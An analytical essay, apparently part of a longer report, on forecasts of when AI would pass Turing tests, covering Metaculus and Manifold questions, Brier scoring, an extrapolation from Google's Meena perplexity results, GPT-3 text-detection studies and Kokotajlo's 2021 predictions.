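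Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a harder test, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine and the human foils to prove that they are human. A Manifold trader took this to mean that the judges would be AI experts, the foils would have doctorates in science or engineering, and each interview would last hours.

| Reading | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
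|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | May 2026 to August 2033 | 171 |
| September 2025 | 11 April 2029 | September 2026 to December 2033 | 174 |
| October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 | 175 |

Metaculus forecasters gave this test a 50% chance of being passed by May 2029 and 75% by October 2033, which implies about 54% by the end of 2029. For the bet, which has the same end-of-2029 deadline, they gave 85%. The two forecasts can be consistent, because the bet doesn't require expert judges and has an organiser committed to running it. But three times as many people forecast the bet, so the gap may partly reflect different groups of forecasters.

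### The silver medal after the contest ended

Some Metaculus questions depend on the Loebner Prize's silver medal, meant for a program that fools half of the judges. One of them, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. Presumably because the contest had stopped, Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" 33 days after it opened, so the forecasts can't be scored.

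Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was more popular, with 791 forecasters, and was not about the medal itself. It had closed by December 2024 with a community forecast of 60%, and half of the forecasts were between 40% and 75%.

A post from May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, explains why the medal would be hard to win. A judge who found a weak point had up to 25 minutes to keep pressing on it. The post also notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If four judges guess, the program fools at least two of them with probability

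1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 69%

By the same method, a machine that wins 59% of its games, as GPT-5 did in the fifteen-minute test, would win silver 81% of the time. ELIZA, which won 17% of its games, would win silver 14% of the time. If four programs as weak as ELIZA entered each contest, more than 40% of contests would award a silver medal, but none ever did. The contest's judges were evidently much harder to fool than paid online workers, so the 81% estimate for GPT-5 is probably too high.

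The post's other claims have had mixed success. Its author thought that an unpractised judge could usually identify a program within two minutes, but players of AI21's game who were talking to a program recognised it only 60% of the time. The author also guessed, correctly for short chats, that a prompt might be enough to stop a program from seeming to know too much, such as the exact population of Norway.

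Forecasters seem to have regarded the silver test as almost the last step before human-level AI. On Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 people gave a median of 1.3 years between a silver pass and AGI. If the three-party result of March 2025 had counted as a silver pass, that median would have put AGI in the summer of 2026.

### Weakly general AI

The most informative history belongs to a question about AI in general. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do four things:

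- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
- score 90% on the Winograd challenge, a set of language puzzles that require common sense
- do well in the maths section of the SAT
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*

An earlier version of the question, Metaculus's *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but it also requires the system to do them without excessive training data and to be able to explain its actions.

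Three articles preserve the early readings: The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Reading | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Earlier in 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
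| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

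The median fell by about 16 years between 2022 and 2023. The Decoder's summary says 25 years, which matches the change since 2020. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release, since the median was already 2028 a month earlier. The Decoder suggests that progress in language models caused the fall. Metaculus forecasters were paying attention to these models before the public was. In 2021, though, they had been very unsure, giving about a 10% chance that such a system would arrive within a few years and another 10% that it would take more than a century.

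It is hard to extract a forecast about conversation from these dates. As with the forecasting tournament's four-part definition of advanced AI, the median for the conversation test alone might be much earlier. People also disagree about which condition is hardest. The 2023 post on the silver medal says the Turing test, because it is the only adversarial one. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. The median date became almost a year earlier between July and October 2026, but forecasters might have changed their minds about conversation, video games, or neither.

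### Manifold's "high quality" market

The *AGI When?* market is meant to resolve to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a demanding, adversarial Turing test. About 1,100 people have traded in it. Its headline figure is an "expected" year, which was about 2032 in autumn 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2034 a month later. A copy of the page saved in May 2026 shows 2046, which looks like a delay of 15 years since April 2025.

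The delay is probably much smaller. The stored *AGI When?* page lacks comments that traders had posted by March 2026, so its 2046 figure is likely older than the copy's date. Two copies from the same day in March show 2036 and 2038.

The headline is also a mean, unlike Metaculus's median. One trader noticed in 2025 that the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier while the headline said 2031. The reason is the last option, 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". It therefore also collects the money of anyone who thinks the test will never happen. Moving ten points of probability from 2029 to 2049 raises the mean by

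0.10 × (2049 − 2029) = 2 years

which is the difference between the two copies from March.

A mean of 2046 would require traders to put less than a fifth of the probability on the years before 2030. But every available price for the bet is above 50%, and the market's description lists the bet as an example of a test that would count. The 2046 figure therefore can't represent a settled view among Manifold's users. A mean of 2036 is compatible with those prices, so a real shift of a few years since 2025 still needs explaining.

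### Why dates moved later after machines passed

Dates can move later simply because time passes. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the long adversarial test a 25% chance of being passed by May 2026. If they spread that chance evenly, about 14 points of it fell before the end of October 2025. Once those months had gone by without a pass, the other 86 points were all that remained, and the new median should be the date by which the old forecast reached

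14 + 86/2 = 57%

That date is around the start of 2030, but the actual median in October was May 2029. This rough calculation suggests that forecasters had become slightly more optimistic over those months, even though their median date had moved five months later.

Forecasters had little reason to become much more optimistic, because the models had passed a much easier test. After Jones and Bergen released the three-party study, a trader on *AGI When?* called it strong evidence that AI could soon pass the full test and bought shares in an early date. Another trader, who had tried the test online, replied that the participants weren't very smart and that this was certainly not a high-quality Turing test. GPT-4 had already come close to 50% in 2023, so anyone following the research probably expected a model to pass in short chats, and shouldn't have changed their forecast much when one did.

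The lack of an organiser matters more for some questions than for others. When somebody asked on *AGI When?* when the tests would take place, another user answered that none seemed to be planned. The market requires only that a capable system exist, but without a test somebody has to decide whether one does. Having an organiser may explain why the bet has higher odds on Metaculus, but its more lenient choice of judges would also raise them.

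Several traders thought AI companies' own choices would make it harder for a machine to pass. One argued that well-behaved AI is easy to detect because companies train it to be better than people rather than to imitate them. Another sold shares in early 2026 because they expected leading models to be "heavily constrained to not appear human", which would delay a pass by years. This objection is no stronger here than it was for the bet, but it could still have moved the forecast date, because selling lowers the price whether or not the seller's reasoning is sound.

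Thin trading makes such effects larger. In about autumn 2024, a user complained on *AGI When?* that one person could swing the expected year unless others were ready to trade against them. The price of 2043 was then three times that of 2042 or 2044, which makes no sense as a forecast. The number of traders has stayed at about 1,100 since. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* market copies a Metaculus question that includes a two-hour adversarial test with pictures and sound. It has 23 traders. Its expected year moved from 2036.04 to 2036.38 in about a year, with hardly any trading. Over a similar period, the median on the original Metaculus question moved from July 2032 to February 2033, and it had reached November 2030 by October 2026.

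Only four people joined Metaculus's adversarial question between February and October 2025, so its forecast date depended on whether earlier forecasters returned to update their predictions.

For the adversarial question, the passing of time and the strict criteria are enough to explain the later date. On Manifold, thin trading and the use of a mean explain most of the large change in the headline. The "weakly general AI" median is harder to explain. In the 11 months from August 2025, it moved 16 months later, which is more than the time that passed, although any of the question's four conditions could be responsible.

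### What can be scored

Few of these questions have an outcome, and those that do mostly concern something other than typed conversation with an ordinary judge.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI by July 2024, as of May 2023 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| "Weak AGI" by the end of 2025, as of March 2025 | 29% | No, going by the open Metaculus question | 0.08 |
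| An AI passes a Turing test for speech in 2025 | 76% at one point | No | 0.58 |
| "Silver" test passed by 2026 | 60% | Depends on the ruling | 0.16 if yes, 0.36 if no |
| Machine wins the bet, Manifold, June 2026 | 54% | Open until the end of 2029 | 0.21 if yes, 0.29 if no |

Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* has the worst score, and it resolved without a test. Its creator took the prediction from a *Forbes* article by Rob Toews and promised to follow Toews's later verdict even if others disagreed. The market resolved to "no" in December 2025 on that basis. The verdict is consistent with the experiment on spoken dialogue, where judges were right 84% of the time, but a different journalist could have reached a different one.

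Two median forecasts for weakly general AI, 18 October 2025 and January 2026, have passed with the question still open. The first was the Metaculus median when a user created Manifold's market on "weak AGI". This is poor evidence against the forecasters, because the event should come after the median about half the time. If the latest median of September 2027 proves correct, the forecast of January 2026 will have been 20 months too early. The 2022 forecast of October 2042 will have been 15 years too late, and the forecast made on 31 October 2022 will have been off by about a year at most.

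A question can also stay open after the event has arguably happened. In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system could meet all four conditions but that nobody had demonstrated it yet, while others may not have updated their forecasts. The same uncertainty affects *AGI When?*, where one trader asked how anybody could know that present-day AI wouldn't already pass. Another was 90% confident that the date would fall between August and December 2026, although the market's headline forecast was 2036 or later.

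### The nearest match to the five-minute test

None of these questions is about when ordinary judges would stop detecting machines in five-minute chats. The people who wrote them were mainly interested in human-level intelligence and wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass with tricks. The Metaculus text that *AGI When?* quotes describes a subset of Turing tests that should be "extremely difficult" to pass without wide knowledge, common sense and skill at deception. This definition excludes a five-minute chat with an online worker.

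The "silver" question is the closest to the event of March 2025. It concerned a test in which judges compare a program with a person, but the traditional format gave them 25 minutes instead of five. The longer test is harder for the machine, so forecasters who gave it a 60% chance of a pass by 2026 should have given the five-minute version at least 60%. If so, Metaculus forecasters thought the March 2025 event more likely than not before it happened, and their Brier score for it would be 0.16 or better. They had reached this view by December 2024, when judges in a two-party test had already taken GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, so the forecast shows at least a few months' foresight, but not necessarily years.

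## Measurements available before 2023 and the date they pointed to

Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold rested mostly on judgement. By the end of 2020 a forecaster could also have extrapolated from published measurements of how well language models predicted words, kept up a conversation and imitated news articles. Most such extrapolations gave a date a few years too early, whereas experts in surveys tended to give dates much too late.

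### Perplexity

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and perplexity measures how well it did on the tokens that actually came next. If it gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

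Perplexity is easy to measure because it requires no judges, only text the model hasn't seen. It also improves predictably. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that each doubling of a model's parameters multiplied its loss by 0.95, provided it had enough text to learn from. But a forecaster still needed to know how perplexity related to passing as human in conversation.

### Google's Meena

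In January 2020, Google introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) contrasted this kind of chatbot with specialised ones that fail when users stray from the expected topic.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) measured how human the chatbot Meena seemed. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues had crowd workers chat with Meena about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. Workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies marked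 sensible and the percentage marked specific.

The second question penalises evasion, which had helped many contest programs. The researchers wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, 70% of its replies made sense but none was specific, so its SSA was 35%.

In free conversation, people made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time, for an average (SSA) of 86%. Meena scored 79%. Mitsuku, which had won the Loebner Prize repeatedly, scored 56%, although the researchers tested its website version rather than the one that competed. XiaoIce, whose flaws Landgrebe and Smith had considered obvious, scored 31%, though its developers said the public version was limited.

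Google also trained many versions of Meena and compared their SSA with their perplexity. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%. The strength of the correlation surprised Adiwardana and colleagues, because earlier research had found that automatic scores agreed poorly with people's ratings of chatbots. They thought that human-level SSA might be within reach if perplexity kept falling, but they gave no date and warned that the trend might not continue.

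The other seven points, from 72% to 79%, came without any fall in perplexity. The researchers changed how Meena chose its words and added a rule that discarded replies repeating earlier ones. These changes closed half the gap between the basic version and people.

### Machine-written text and untrained readers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether people could tell machine-written news articles from human ones. For each of several models, about 80 Americans read articles of around 200 words and said whether a person or a machine had written them. The test included a deliberately bad model to check that readers were paying attention, much as Jones and Bergen later used ELIZA.

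| Model | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (the full GPT-3) | 52% |

The 95% confidence interval for readers' accuracy with the full GPT-3 runs from 49% to 54%, so they may have been guessing. The largest GPT-3 model was 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and readers' advantage over guessing fell from 26 percentage points with the smallest to 2 with the largest. On average, each tenfold increase in size cut that advantage by a little more than half, although the decline wasn't perfectly smooth.

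When the researchers repeated the test with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%, even though longer articles should give readers more chances to find a mistake. Readers judged the most convincing of the short articles, about a split in the United Methodist Church, correctly only 12% of the time.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to stories and recipes. Its 780 online workers identified the writer correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was the older GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. The researchers then briefly trained 1,170 other workers with written advice, practice examples with the answers explained, or pairs of human and machine texts. The highest accuracy after training was 55%.

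The workers' explanations suggest why. They mentioned spelling, grammar and style far more often than content, and they cited the same feature for opposite conclusions. One thought that AI usually "has terrible grammer". Training on more than a few examples might have worked better, so the 55% is weak evidence about what an expert could do.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts for *Can Humans Tell?* and found that people could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six models, including one with only 7 billion parameters. In a 2020 test with a GPT-3 model of about that size, readers identified articles correctly 60% of the time. The tests differ, but the comparison suggests that small models have improved a lot, and a forecaster who looked only at size would have missed that.

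Ordinary readers had almost lost the ability to spot machine-written news five years before ordinary judges lost the ability to spot machines in paired chats. Readers can't question an article the way judges can question a chat partner, so the reading tests were a useful early warning but a poor guide to when machines would pass as human in conversation.

### An extrapolation from the end of 2020

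Meena's results concern conversation, so they offer a better starting point. The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. Ordinary judges will stop detecting a machine when its SSA reaches the human level of 86%.
2. SSA rises by 3 points each time perplexity falls by 1. The Meena paper plots this line without stating its slope, so 2 and 4 points are worth trying too.
3. Doubling a chatbot's parameters multiplies its loss by 0.95, as in the scaling laws.
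4. There is enough recorded conversation to train the larger model. This is doubtful, since Meena was already big enough to overfit its 40 billion words, which means learning their details at the expense of predicting new text.

The basic version of Meena had an SSA of 72%, so the perplexity *P* that it needs comes from

72 + 3 × (10.2 − *P*) = 86, which gives *P* ≈ 5.53

The number of doublings that would bring the loss down from ln 10.2 to ln 5.53 is

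ln(ln 10.2 / ln 5.53) / ln(1/0.95) ≈ 5.96

Meena would therefore have to be about 62 times as large (2^5.96), with 160 billion parameters. If the fixes that raised Meena to 79% work equally well on a larger model, that model needs only another 7 points and can have far fewer than 160 billion parameters.

| SSA points gained per point of perplexity | Size needed, starting from 72% | Size needed, starting from 79% |
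|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 trillion parameters | 39 billion |
| 3 | 160 billion | 13 billion |
| 4 | 39 billion | 8 billion |

The largest model described in 2020, GPT-3, already had 175 billion parameters. In five of the six cases, a model no larger than that would have been enough if it were trained on conversations. Allowing a year for that training gives a date of about the end of 2021.

The remaining case requires a model 170 times the size of GPT-3, or 7.4 doublings. If the largest models doubled in size every year from May 2020, one that large would arrive in late 2027. The full range therefore runs from the end of 2021 to late 2027. The upper limit is not firm, because perplexity can't fall below 1, so if the slope is less than about 1.5, even perfect prediction would not bring SSA to 86%.

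The three-party result of March 2025 falls within that range, but the most likely date was more than three years too early. If the five-minute test is the right comparison for the AGI-09 survey, the survey's median was 15 years too late, a much larger error.

Another plausible target would have given a more accurate date, but for a bad reason. In a 2020 presentation, Omohundro claimed that people had a perplexity of about 12 at predicting words, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. By the same scaling rule, GPT-3 would need 3.8 doublings to match that. At one doubling a year, that gives March 2024, a few months before Meta released Llama-3.1-405B.

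This date now looks accurate, but *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) points out that the two figures behind it came from different texts. The paper's own experiments found that even small models predicted the next token better than people did. Machines had therefore passed human level on this measure while they were still poor at conversation.

### What the calculation leaves out

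SSA is an average over many replies, but a judge may need only one bad reply to identify the machine. If each reply makes sense with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that seven in a row make sense is *s*⁷. Seven is the minimum number of replies in one of Meena's conversations.

| Replies that make sense | Chance that seven in a row do |
|---|---|
| 97% (people) | 81% |
| 90% | 48% |
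| 72% (Mitsuku) | 10% |

A machine that is seven points worse than a person on each reply is therefore far more likely to say something odd during a short chat. A machine could also reach an SSA of 86% by being more specific than people while making less sense, which a judge would probably notice.

In one conversation, the basic version of Meena wrote that it would love to go to Japan, then repeated this almost word for word four more times, even after the user accused it of lying. About a third of its conversations contained some repetition of this kind. The crowd workers who rated Meena knew it was a chatbot and had no reason to try to expose it.

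Even a perfect forecast of perplexity would not have told anyone when judges would be fooled. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar point in *direct approach*, which notes that scaling laws predict only the loss and that people need some way to interpret it. One way is to ask how much text an ideal judge would need. If a model's loss is *D* above the lowest possible, each token that a person writes adds *D* on average to the log odds that a person wrote it. Starting from even odds, an ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about

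ln 100 / *D* ≈ 4.6 / *D* tokens

With *D* at 0.05, this is 92 tokens, or roughly 70 words. Human judges need far more text than that, since they miss most of the statistical differences that software can detect. In 2020 no one had a good estimate of how much more they need.

The calculation also leaves out how companies would train their models. Meena learned from people's conversations, so it talked like a person without being instructed to, even telling one user that it had heard a joke in the food court at the mall. Companies later trained their chatbots to be helpful assistants, which made them more useful but easier to recognise. Without a persona, GPT-4o was no better than ELIZA at passing as human. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict this change in training as well as the improvement in models.

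A good prompt can largely undo this training, as the persona did for GPT-4.5. Evidence from 2020 already showed that prompts mattered. GPT-3 often treated the opening sentence of a news story as a tweet and wrote replies to it, so the researchers put three real articles in the prompt first. But nobody could have predicted from this how much a persona would help a model five years later.

Of the factors the extrapolation omitted, live questioning and assistant training make the date later, while a good persona makes it earlier. The extrapolated date was too early, which fits the idea that live questioning mattered most, but one outcome isn't enough to separate the three effects.

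### When machines could pass and when somebody showed it

Jones and Bergen reported Llama-3.1-405B's success in March 2025, but Meta had released the same model for download eight months earlier, in July 2024. Anybody with enough computing power could have given it a similar persona prompt that day. Ordinary judges had therefore probably become unable to detect the best machines by July 2024, although there was no published evidence of it.

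The ability may be older still, since GPT-4 came close in 2023. The date it first appeared is therefore uncertain by at least a year, though the date of the demonstration is known to the day. The extrapolated date of late 2021 was about two and a half years too early if measured against July 2024, and more than three if measured against the demonstration.

The lag was much shorter for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about a month before Jones and Bergen published. They already had a working experiment and could add the new model to it. To predict a published result, a forecaster therefore has to estimate both when companies will build a model and how soon researchers will test it.

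Companies can lengthen the lag by not releasing a model. According to IBTimes' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Google's executives refused to release Meena over concerns about safety and fairness. Two of its developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character. Outside researchers couldn't run a Turing test on Meena while it was unreleased, so the best public evidence came from Google's own ratings.

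### What people who followed the trends predicted

Shazeer made bolder claims about Meena in an internal memo than those in its paper. He predicted that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Meena did neither, but people now ask chatbots many questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so he was at least right about the kind of product that would compete with search.

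The essayist Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis*, argued after GPT-3 came out that old forecasts based on the falling price of computing were holding up. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated, roughly correctly, that computing would be cheap enough for the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. But Gwern also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race. This prediction was badly wrong, which matters for the date because companies competing with each other paid for the models that later passed as human.

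*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* made projections from GPT-3's scores on standard tests of language ability. Its author guessed that the projections would prove too low, but called this speculation. The projections were about test scores, so they gave no date by which a machine would fool a judge.

The most detailed forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. On 6 August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story of the next five years. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced his next forecast, also lists some of what the 2021 forecast got wrong.

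| Kokotajlo's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By 2023, revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Right, in Collier's view |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| No substantially bigger models in 2024 | Wrong |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong, it got worse |
| AI propaganda grows greatly from 2024 and splits the internet into political camps by 2026 | Mostly wrong |
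| By 2025, developers care more about letting models work longer before answering than about making them bigger | Largely right |
| AI beats people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Right but too low, since Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |

*What 2026 looks like* also cites an estimate that the world market for chatbots was about $2 billion in 2021 and would grow 30% a year. Kokotajlo predicted faster growth. By the end of 2023, according to Collier, OpenAI alone was earning more than $2 billion a year.

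Kokotajlo got these results by asking what people would do next with the technology they already had. He reasoned that once a model could predict text, developers would train it to chat, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and then to work with other models. He also extrapolated the growth in model size. He told Collier that he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

The prediction about *Diplomacy* comes closest to a Turing test, because the game's players negotiate with one another, though none of these predictions is about Turing test judges. Kokotajlo recalled that Cicero, the program that succeeded in 2022, played anonymously, and that its developers feared people would trick it if they knew it was a machine. Cicero therefore seems to have passed as human with people who weren't looking for a machine, at least while they talked about the game. This happened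 earlier than he had forecast.

### Whether the date was foreseeable

There is a good case that a careful person could have foreseen a date in the 2020s from evidence that was public by the end of 2020. Readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from ones written by people, Meena scored seven points below people in conversation, and researchers had a formula for how models would improve as they grew larger. A forecaster only had to predict that companies would continue to enlarge and train the same kind of program.

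Some people used this evidence. Well before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become popular, and Metaculus forecasters had also moved their dates earlier by the time it was released. The AI researchers who answered the 2022 survey had access to the same measurements but still underestimated what ChatGPT would soon do. This suggests that paying attention to trends gave forecasters an advantage.

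The extrapolation from Meena may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Meena seems the natural starting point only to someone who knows that large language models succeeded. In January 2020 a forecaster could have started instead from the Loebner Prize, where the winners were still scripts and progress was hard to see.

A forecaster who had chosen Meena could still get 2021, 2027 or no date at all by changing one slope. With Omohundro's figure as the target, the date was 2024. Nobody in 2020 had a good reason to prefer the choices that give a date near 2025, and the one that came closest rested on a faulty comparison. Adiwardana and colleagues had the best access to the data and still didn't know whether their trend would continue.

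People also remember only the successful forecasters. Collier interviewed Kokotajlo because his 2021 story had turned out well, but a fair test would include everyone who wrote a similar story that year. Kokotajlo mentioned people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had followed the same trends and expected human-level AI by now, which was too early. He considers them a small minority compared with the people who dismissed the idea for years. That may be true, but nobody has counted.

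A dated forecast of when machines would pass as human to ordinary judges in short chats would be much better evidence than a calculation made afterwards, but none of these writers made one. Based on the measurements, a forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have said that machines would probably pass before 2030, but could not have justified naming 2025.
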